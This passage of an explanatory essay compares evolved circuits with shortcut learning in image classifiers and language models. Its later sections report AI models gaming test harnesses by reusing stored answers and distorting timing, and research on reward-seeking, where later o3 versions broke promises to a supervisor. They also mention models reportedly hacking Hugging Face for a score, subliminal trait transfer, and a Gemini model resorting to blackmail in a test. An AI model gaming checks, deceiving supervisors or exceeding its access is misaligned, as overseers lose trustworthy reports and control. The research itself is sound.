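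A network trained only to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. These tokens differed between hospitals, but covering them would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images could explain this.

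A network built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no mistakes in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive held the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%, so the type of machine was a useful clue to whether a patient had pneumonia.

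Part of the difference between hospitals came from the labels. The program that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, while the other two hospitals had stricter labels. A network could therefore score better by learning which hospital had the looser definition.

Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for classifiers of this condition. A classifier that relies on the drain may miss patients not yet treated, who most need a diagnosis. It could still score well on another hospital's archive, because hospitals everywhere use drains. Layzell's NOT gate similarly kept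 working with new transistors as long as the oscilloscope stayed attached.

### Features that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but enough to make a network change its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from faint patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. Many researchers had regarded the errors as quirks of the networks.

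They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguished:

- a useful feature, for which the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- a robustly useful feature, for which the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the most harmful small change allowed to each image

Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 in photographs of cats and −0.1 in photographs of dogs, and an opponent can shift it by 0.2. The texture is useful because the average of y × f(x) is 0.1, but the opponent can lower that average to −0.1. If ear shape measures +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the same shift lowers its average only to 0.8, so ear shape is robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both features and doesn't penalize it for relying on the texture.

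To test whether such faint features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues created a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, and chose another class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the result "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

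In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so every dog was labeled "cat", for example. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table gives the percent accuracy on normal test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
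|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with a fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the training set for the last row, anything that looks like a dog is labeled "cat", so a network that relied on visible shapes would call normal dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The network trained on this set was right on 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, more than four times the rate expected from guessing. It must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

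In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, objected that the new network might have learned from faint traces of ordinary visible features in the alterations, such as a weak outline of a cat. He calculated that these could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in a version with random labels, which considerably weakens the evidence from that version. Such traces are a less likely explanation for the results with fixed wrong labels, because the faint traces of a cat would have to outweigh a clearly visible dog.

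In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that use no helpful pattern in the data. A network trained on them does not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have more than one cause, but replied that networks will remain vulnerable as long as training lets them use fragile features.

People may also be able to see some of the features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed how a computer would label them. For most of the images, they were right much more often than chance.

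Unlike the lens fringes and the hospital tokens, these features are related to what the picture shows. They work on new photographs from the same source. Whether relying on them is a hidden dependency depends on how people intend to use the classifier. It is one if that use includes images that an opponent has altered, because nobody altered the training images.

### Identical training, different weaknesses

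In each of these three cases, training favoured a feature that improved the score. But several ways of solving a task often do equally well on a standard test, and then chance decides which one a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data.

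They distinguish underspecification from structural shortcuts, such as ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The ink contains information that may not be in the rest of the picture, so the network with the best standard score has to use it, and every copy should fail in the same way when the ink is missing. If training is underspecified, the copies fail in different ways.

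D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. On standard test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the standard photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The copies resemble chips from one batch, which all pass the factory's tests but have slightly different delays that an unclocked circuit may depend on.

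More data and a larger model reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier that had first trained on about 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. On photographs with very low contrast, they averaged 46.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The researchers found a similar effect in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random seed of the final stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but the researchers estimated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For two of the copies, they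 compared the predicted risk of disease with the actual rate. The two copies' predictions were almost equally accurate for the four familiar cameras, but their accuracy clearly differed for the new one.

The variation between copies is evidence of sensitivity but not of exploitation, since no image from the new camera affected training.

### What large pretrained models retain

The networks in these studies are small and old by current standards. Developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, and adapt it to their own task. More varied data should make any one camera or hospital less useful as a clue to the label.

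In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 pretrained image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and ideally produces similar features for pictures of similar things. Some of the encoders had learned from labelled photographs, some from photographs alone, and others, including OpenAI's CLIP, from matching pictures with text.

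The researchers first checked whether the features contain information about how a picture was processed. They saved ImageNet photographs with one of six JPEG compression settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the features. With the image-text encoders, the classifier's accuracy could exceed 80%, compared with 17% for guessing. It did as well at detecting sharpening and resizing. These changes are often too subtle for people to notice.

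They then looked for traces of the camera in 356,459 photographs from Flickr. People may use different cameras for different subjects, so the researchers covered the middle 95% of each picture to keep the subject from revealing the camera. The remaining border was too narrow for the encoders to recognise the subject. No photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. A classifier had to choose between nine camera manufacturers, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. Its accuracy exceeded 20% with every image-text encoder, and 30% with some.

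These results show only that the features contain the information. To find out whether it affects other tasks, Ramos and colleagues classified photographs by comparing each one with the most similar training photographs. They varied which of the training photographs had the same compression setting as the test photograph:

- If only photographs of the correct class shared its setting, accuracy could rise.
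- If only photographs of the wrong classes shared its setting, accuracy could fall sharply.
- If the settings were assigned at random, accuracy was usually just slightly lower than when all the photographs had the same setting.

The traces therefore do little harm when they are unrelated to the answer. The first two arrangements are extreme and artificial, but Zech and colleagues found the same problem occurring naturally where one hospital had far more pneumonia than another.

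For a test with real cameras, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its match in a collection. Some encoders were almost perfect when the wrong photographs in the collection came from a different type of camera than the given photograph. When the wrong photographs came from the same type of camera, the success rate of one of these encoders dropped below 85%. All 47 encoders did worse in the second case, and the image-text encoders had the largest drops.

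The training method seems to be part of the reason. Encoders trained on photographs alone usually see copies with random blurring and colour changes, which make small traces of processing less useful. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder with and without such changes, and the changes greatly reduced both the traces of processing and their effect on classification. They also weakened the traces of the camera, but less consistently. This explanation is incomplete, because some image-text encoders trained without these changes, such as Google's SigLIP, also retain less information about compression.

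Medical foundation models retain similar traces. In pathology, laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on tissue images from 34 medical centres, and point out that the usual training methods are designed to capture any difference in the data, including technical ones. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the sample came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

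The researchers also calculated a robustness index, which measures whether the images a model treats as similar share the same biology or the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, so none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), which suggests that more data helps. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), further training raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87.

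An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), found that when a classifier built on these models got the type of cancer wrong, the cause was often the image's similarity to images of other cancers from the same centre. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found that the scanner also matters.

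Other studies found smaller effects on the final diagnosis. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared model results for the same prostate slides scanned on three scanners. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between scanners on cancer grade was 0.956 for a model built specifically for this task, and 0.905 and 0.929 for two systems based on foundation models. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most differences were of a single grade.

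This is consistent with the findings about hospital traces, because rescanning a slide changes the scanner but not the cutting or staining. A model can also contain information about the scanner without using it for a diagnosis, especially if the scanner predicted the diagnosis poorly in the training data. But good agreement between scanners is weak evidence of how the model would handle slides from a laboratory with different stains.

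*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on slides of 14 types of soft tissue tumour, including slides stained at other institutions. Foundation models handled the outside slides better than an older type of network did, but even the best lost 6 to 10% of their accuracy on them. Scanner differences were a major cause. Adding a few slides stained elsewhere to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss.

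## Language models that depend on their training environment

An image classifier usually learns from a fixed collection of pictures. Language models also go through reinforcement learning, so their substrate includes the software that tests and scores their answers. This software includes a grader and a test harness that runs the model's code and measures the results. The model's starting weights are also part of the substrate, because they affect what later training does.

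### GPU code that only seemed fast

GPUs run small programs called kernels that each perform an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, so several groups have used language models to write them. The KernelBench benchmark supplies a correct but unoptimised version of each operation. Its harness checks that a new kernel gives the same output, then measures how much faster it runs.

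In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels for Nvidia's GPUs, and reported very large speed-ups. Outside programmers tried the kernels and could not reproduce some of the speed-ups. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code's use of memory that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a fault of this kind in KernelBench. The harness ran the correct version first, then put the new kernel's output in the same memory, which still held the right answers. A kernel that calculated only part of the output could therefore pass. Garvie and colleagues' circuits had similarly benefited from charge left over from earlier tests. The researchers fixed KernelBench by running the new kernel before the correct version, so there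 were no answers to reuse.

Sakana's researchers later listed the faulty KernelBench tasks. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), leaving these tasks out reduced the overall speed-up from 3.13 times to 1.49 times, which is equivalent to cutting running time by about one-third instead of about two-thirds.

Sakana's researchers also found that models wrote kernels that gave right answers for the test inputs but wrong ones for other inputs they should have handled. These kernels had a hidden dependency on the test inputs. The case of the reused memory, by contrast, was a scoring fault, like the radio circuit's, because that kernel did not do its job even during the test.

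Models can also exploit faults in how a harness times their code. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams, at once. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote code that created extra streams, which distorted the harness's timing. The harness recorded an 18-fold speed-up, although the calculation was no faster. This is clear exploitation, because the extra reward came only from the fault in the harness. The researchers add that people often have to inspect code carefully to notice such tricks.

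*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, used automatic checks during each run and a language model that read the code to detect submissions like this from AI agents. Together, these flagged 589 of about 4,060 submissions.

| What the code did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in a less precise number format | 259 | 6.4% |
| Interfered with the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
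| Put work in streams that the harness did not time | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saved correct answers and reused them | 67 | 1.6% |
| All kinds, including rarer ones | 589 | 14.5% |

In the most common case, the code might calculate in FP16 when the task called for FP32, then convert the result back. Such a kernel may really be faster, but its answers contain larger rounding errors. A harness has to allow small differences, because even correct kernels can add numbers in different orders. The 14.5% includes only what the checks caught, so the true rate may be higher. It also doesn't show whether the agents had learned these tricks in training or worked them out during the task.

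### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

A model can exploit a fault in a harness without having a concept of one. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means taking actions the designers did not intend that earn a high reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward, then acting on the conclusion.

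Meinke's example of hacking without seeking is a program that controlled a boat in a racing game and learned to go round in circles for points. The evolved circuits are another example, since none of them contained a representation of its fitness function. In the opposite case, seeking without hacking, a model could rig the tests for its code but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. It behaves as intended, but might rig the tests if it expected no competent grader.

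A reward-seeking model and one that simply does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They compare the problem to a pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals but looked accurate on data like its training data.

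They could have described the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe the description or might recognise it as a test. Instead, they trained the model on invented articles, memos and other documents:

1. They chose a matter of style in the programming language Python, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better.
2. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents in which the grader prefers one style, and as many in which a rival authority prefers the other. The rival was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented European law.
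3. They trained one copy of the model on both sets of documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

If f is one of the styles and R is the share of solutions that use it, then

gap = R(grader wants f, rival wants the other style) − R(grader wants the other style, rival wants f)

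A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For the style tests, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 80% counts about the same as one from 80% to 94%, because each multiplies the odds by about four. Without the conversion, any increase in a style that the model already used nearly all the time would look tiny.

The rival is necessary because a model may assume that different authorities agree. In an early trial without one, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents in which European law favoured a particular style, the model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and it adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

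To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the users and the leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please.

### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions were more likely to follow the grader over the other authorities. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, the difference in how much the versions followed each one changed little or not at all during the run. This makes it less likely that the later versions were simply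 following all the documents more closely.

The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. Some copies had trained on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Other copies had trained on documents that reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, in about 300 attempts each.

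| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before training on any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore made little difference, while believing that it rewards honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model more honest regardless of what the grader rewards. The difference in rates between the copies trained on the two sets of documents is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

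A gpt-oss-120b model that had learned during training to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is further evidence that rewarding a model for exploiting its harness can make its behaviour depend more on the grader in other tasks.

The most direct evidence that models learn to think about the grader because doing so earns reward comes from Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that the model's unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, much as underflow raised the score of Foerster's linear network.

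The o3 results come from a single training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The researchers also acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents could have favoured one authority. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, so reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers does not always produce it.

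Meinke, who co-authored the o3 study, nevertheless considers reward-seeking common in current models and expects it to generalise badly. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a high score. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that action itself, but that the models' habit of pursuing reward led them to it.

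### How a trait spreads during training

Højmark and colleagues followed one trait through one training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework quantifies the different training pressures on a trait, so researchers could use measurements to settle arguments that have mostly been qualitative.

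*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses a small training model in which the change in a trait can be worked out exactly. It uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, T the average of s over all the model's answers, and ω an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

new T − old T = Cov(ω, s) = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s)

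The averages on the right use the old probabilities. The trait becomes more common if the answers that gain probability tend to have more of it.

Suppose a model answers a question in one of two ways, each half the time. One answer is right and happens to be polite (s = 1), and the other is wrong and blunt (s = 0). An update raises the probability of the right answer to 60%, so ω is 1.2 for that answer and 0.8 for the wrong one. The average of ω × s is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, and the product of the averages is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The difference, 0.1, is the increase in average politeness, from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the grader never rewarded politeness.

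The paper's model keeps the rewards fixed and varies which answers have the trait. Reward grows identically each time, but the trait changes differently. An increase in a trait during training therefore doesn't prove exploitation, because the trait may only have accompanied something else that earned the reward. The upward trend in o3 is ambiguous for the same reason, which is why the experiment on Claude Fable 5 matters.

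The Price equation also applies to a population of evolved circuits, where s is some property of a circuit and ω is its relative number of offspring. The full equation has a second term for changes between parents and offspring, such as those caused by mutation. This term is zero in the language-model example because the amount of the trait in each answer never changes.

### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

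Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets less practice as the number of environments grows. Reward-seeking could be one of the favoured strategies, because every environment has something that determines the reward.

Suppose training consists of B practice steps divided equally among n environments, and a strategy in one environment gains a fraction c of the benefit of practice in any other. A local trick, for which c is zero, gets B/n steps of practice. A general strategy gets the equivalent of

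B/n + c × (B − B/n)

With 1,000 training steps, ten environments and c = 0.1, the local trick gets 100 steps and the general strategy gets the equivalent of 190. With 100 environments, the local trick gets 10 steps and the general strategy gets the equivalent of 109. The general strategy's advantage grows from about 2:1 to about 11:1 for the same total amount of training.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, describes a more detailed case in which a model either reasons about reward or uses a skill specific to each environment. The model improves at whichever approach it uses, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common. In simulations, the less often a model reasoned about reward at first, the more environments it needed before that reasoning took over. Plotting the initial frequency of this reasoning against the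 number of environments needed, both on logarithmic scales, gave a nearly straight line.

The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward gives the model an advantage on average and that it carries over to other environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The essay also sorts every answer into one of the two approaches and assumes that progress in one never helps the other. It describes some of these assumptions as unrealistic.

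Readers of the essay raised further objections. One suggested accounting for how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking helps only a model that already has the specific skill, the model might do better to keep improving that skill. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also works in many environments, so varied training could strengthen ordinary general abilities as well as reward-seeking.

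Van der Weij and colleagues report that they verified their framework in several reinforcement learning systems. The framework's prediction about variety is harder to check than its account of changes in a trait, because it requires comparing training runs that use the same computing power but different numbers of environments. *Physics of RL* proposes such experiments, beginning with models and environments in which researchers can measure the advantage of reward-seeking, but does not carry them out. The o3 results cannot confirm or refute this prediction because they follow one run over time.

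The prediction fits Garvie and colleagues' results with robot controllers, but varied tests can still favour solutions that depend on something all the test conditions share. In all training environments, something grades the answers, which complicates using varied training as a safeguard.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

A trait can also spread through training data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A prompt tells one language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A second model, the student, trains on these lists, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

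Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in another small open model, Google's Gemma 3. It occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights w₀, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by d, giving it some trait. Let J be the table of slopes that shows how the output for some prompt, such as a list of numbers, changes with each weight. The teacher's output on this prompt then changes by about Jd. If the student takes a small gradient step to copy the new output, with squared error as its loss, its weights change by

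η × Jᵀ(Jd)

where η is the step size. Multiplying each entry in this change by the matching entry in d and adding up the results gives η × |Jd|², which cannot be negative. The student's weights therefore never move against the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the prompt is about. Unless Jd is zero, they move at least partly in the same direction.

In a simple example, the teacher and student are models with two weights, w₁ and w₂, which all start at 1. Each model's output on number lists is w₁, and its liking for cats is w₁ + w₂, which starts at 2. Training the teacher to like cats raises both of its weights to 1.1, so its number output rises to 1.1 and its liking for cats to 2.2. The student is then trained to copy only the teacher's number output, which raises its w₁ to 1.1 and leaves its w₂ at 1. Its liking for cats is now 2.1, so it has picked up half of the teacher's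 change without any data about cats.

In another model, the same number output could be w₁ while the liking for cats is 2 + w₂ − w₁. The liking also starts at 2, but copying the teacher's numbers would lower it to 1.9. In a large network, the starting weights determine how changing one kind of output affects the others. The theorem therefore requires the two models to start from the same weights.

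The theorem also covers only one small training step, while actual training takes many, and it does not predict the size of the effect. It does not directly apply to the cat experiment, because the teacher's trait there came from a prompt instead of a change to its weights.

The number lists resemble a configuration that works on only one chip, such as Whitley and colleagues' oscillator. The teacher's numbers can give a student with matching starting weights a preference for cats, while a student with different weights may learn only the numbers. However, the search selected the oscillator's bits for their effect on that chip, whereas nobody selected the numbers for their effect on the student. The trait's transfer is a side effect that depends on the starting weights, which makes it a case of sensitivity without exploitation.

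*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect also depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a common way to train adapters, which developers also use to adjust models for analog hardware. The researchers focused on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains customers' versions of GPT models. The theorem does not require adapters, but it does not guarantee a noticeable effect without them.

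Something similar may happen when companies train their main models. Developers often train a model on another model's answers, after removing any that show unwanted traits. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that this filtering often works surprisingly badly. At Google DeepMind, they studied a version of Gemini that was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both behaviours largely to the model that had written the training answers.

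Having a different model write the answers to certain small sets of prompts removed both behaviours, but leaving those prompts out did not. The replacement answers may have worked against the behaviours, which the remaining data could still pass on. Engels and Nanda discuss seven possible reasons why filtering failed, including subliminal learning and the chance that the filter misses very mild examples of the behaviour, which then lead to stronger ones. They still do not know which answers, or which features of them, pass the behaviours on.

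## How far the circuits support expectations about trained networks

The table compares the main cases. The third column shows whether the property affected the score that guided the search, and the fourth shows whether the property stayed the same during the search.

| Case | Property | Affected the score? | Constant during the search? | Exploitation or sensitivity | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
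| Tone circuit | Unidentified slow change inside the chip | Yes | Yes | Exploitation | Compared two early circuits with the same logic diagram |
| NOT gate | Oscilloscope's resistance | Yes | Yes | Exploitation | Noticed a missing connection, then unplugged the oscilloscope |
| Radio circuits | Signals from nearby PCs, probably | Yes | For each 2-millisecond test | Probably exploitation | Watched the output on an oscilloscope |
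| Oscillators near a soldering iron | Undisturbed power supply | Rarely | Nearly always | Sensitivity | Someone unplugged the iron |
| Foerster's linear network | Underflow | Yes | Yes | Exploitation | Planned it |
| Language models' answers | Order in which a GPU adds numbers | Slightly | No | Sensitivity | Repeated the same request |
| Memristor network | One device's response | Yes | Yes | Probably exploitation | Tried the weights on other devices |
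| Patch-puzzle network | Colour fringes from the lens | Yes | Yes, in some cameras | Exploitation | Looked at which patches it matched |
| Pneumonia classifier | Marks left by the hospital | Yes | Yes | Exploitation | Varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital |
| Model-written GPU code | Faults in the test harness | Yes | Yes | Exploitation | Inspected the code and ran it again |
| Late version of o3 | Beliefs about the grader | Probably | Something always graded it | Not settled | Trained copies on opposite beliefs |
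| Students trained on number lists | Starting weights shared with the teacher | No | Yes | Sensitivity | Tried students with other starting weights |

Every exploited property affected the score and stayed the same for at least the length of a test. The table can't show how often exploitation happens, because researchers published most of these cases after noticing something odd.

### How people have used the circuits in arguments about AI

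Bird and Layzell wrote, cautiously, that unconstrained evolution on real hardware "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures that walked and swam, had written more strongly in 1994 that bugs in a physics simulation, even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay about a well-known AI anecdote, quotes the passage from Sims.

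In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who run evolutionary searches, and concluded that surprising results are "common, rather than a rare exception". In their view, it is often easier for evolution to use a loophole in the score than to do what the researcher wanted. They connect this to AI safety, where many researchers worry that a reward that looks sensible will produce harmful behaviour.

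One good example is enough to show that a search can exploit an unintended property, but not that searches commonly do.

Some accounts also make the circuits seem more striking than they were. Thompson found that the tone circuit worked perfectly over a range of 10 degrees and made only brief errors somewhat outside it, but Lehman and colleagues say that it worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab". They also say that it exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its chip, but in the paper they cite, Thompson moved it only to another region of the same chip. They do list the circuit among valid solutions that went beyond what the researchers expected, separately from bugs and badly chosen scores.

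The radio has had a larger role in arguments about AI risk. Nick Bostrom alludes to it only in passing in *Superintelligence*, according to an article in How We Get To Next. The article itself treats the radio as a small-scale preview of an AI that people cannot contain, because the search used equipment that the researchers had not considered part of the experiment.

Bird and Layzell saw a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly, but that article describes the output as "a reliable sine wave". The circuits ran on a real board, so the article is also wrong to describe the search as "escaping the boundaries of the simulation". Radio waves could reach the board from the start, and nobody had tried to keep them out. The radio is therefore evidence that researchers can overlook part of a search's surroundings, but not that a search can overcome attempts to contain it.

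### What a collection of surprises leaves out

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They did not count the experiments in which nothing surprising happened, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often surprises occur. Many of the surprises were also welcome, such as simulated creatures that evolved something like muscles and bones.

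There is also a bias toward underreporting. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, so many cases of exploitation may never appear in print. The real rate could be higher or lower than the published stories suggest.

Stories also change as people retell them. In the best-known one, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because all the tank pictures were taken in the same weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares many versions, which differ in the decade, the army, the photographs and what the network learned. The story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in the early 1960s whether a network might be detecting brightness. Apparently nobody ever showed that it was.

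Another popular story is about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The researchers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice the fault.

The essay acknowledges that networks can learn from biased data but argues that this is probably not a particularly common or serious problem. In a passage about the technology of 2017, it says that developers make simple cues less useful by randomly cropping, brightening and recolouring training images, and that they usually start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection. It adds that if biased data often made finished systems useless, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need the tank story.

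In a 2011 study, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. In one case, accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57% to 36%. That is a large loss, but the classifier had clearly learned something about cars, and no classifier's accuracy fell close to zero.

This is a good argument against expecting networks to fail completely, but a weaker one against expecting partial dependencies, which can remain in a useful system. The pneumonia classifier trained on two hospitals still worked at a third, but less well than its original score suggested. In one of the essay's real examples, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned to recognise the bubbles. Dietterich discovered this from a saliency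 map, which shows the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer.

### Differences between the circuits and networks

The evolved circuits were much smaller than modern networks, which can have billions of weights. The tone circuit used 32 cells, and Stoica and colleagues wrote in 2004 that most published evolved designs had fewer than 20 components. It is unclear how this difference in size affects the comparison, because a larger design has more ways to pick up a dependency but also more ways to do the task without one.

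Most of the circuits were also tested on a single device during the search, so the search did not select for portability. Some still worked far outside the conditions they were tested in. The tone circuit gave the right answer for frequencies far from the two it evolved with. The gate that switched between NAND and NOR evolved with signals of about 1 kHz but also worked at 1 MHz when it had a smaller load to drive.

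Lehman and colleagues describe the same result in robots. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small robots that had to drive towards a light. Some of the robots spun towards it instead of steering in the usual way. Spinning looked inefficient, but hardware differences between the robots affected it less than they affected the textbook design.

Stoica and colleagues come closest to giving a general estimate for circuits. They report that evolved designs normally failed outside the conditions of the search, but that most of their own partly tested circuits passed the later checks. They give no count for either statement.

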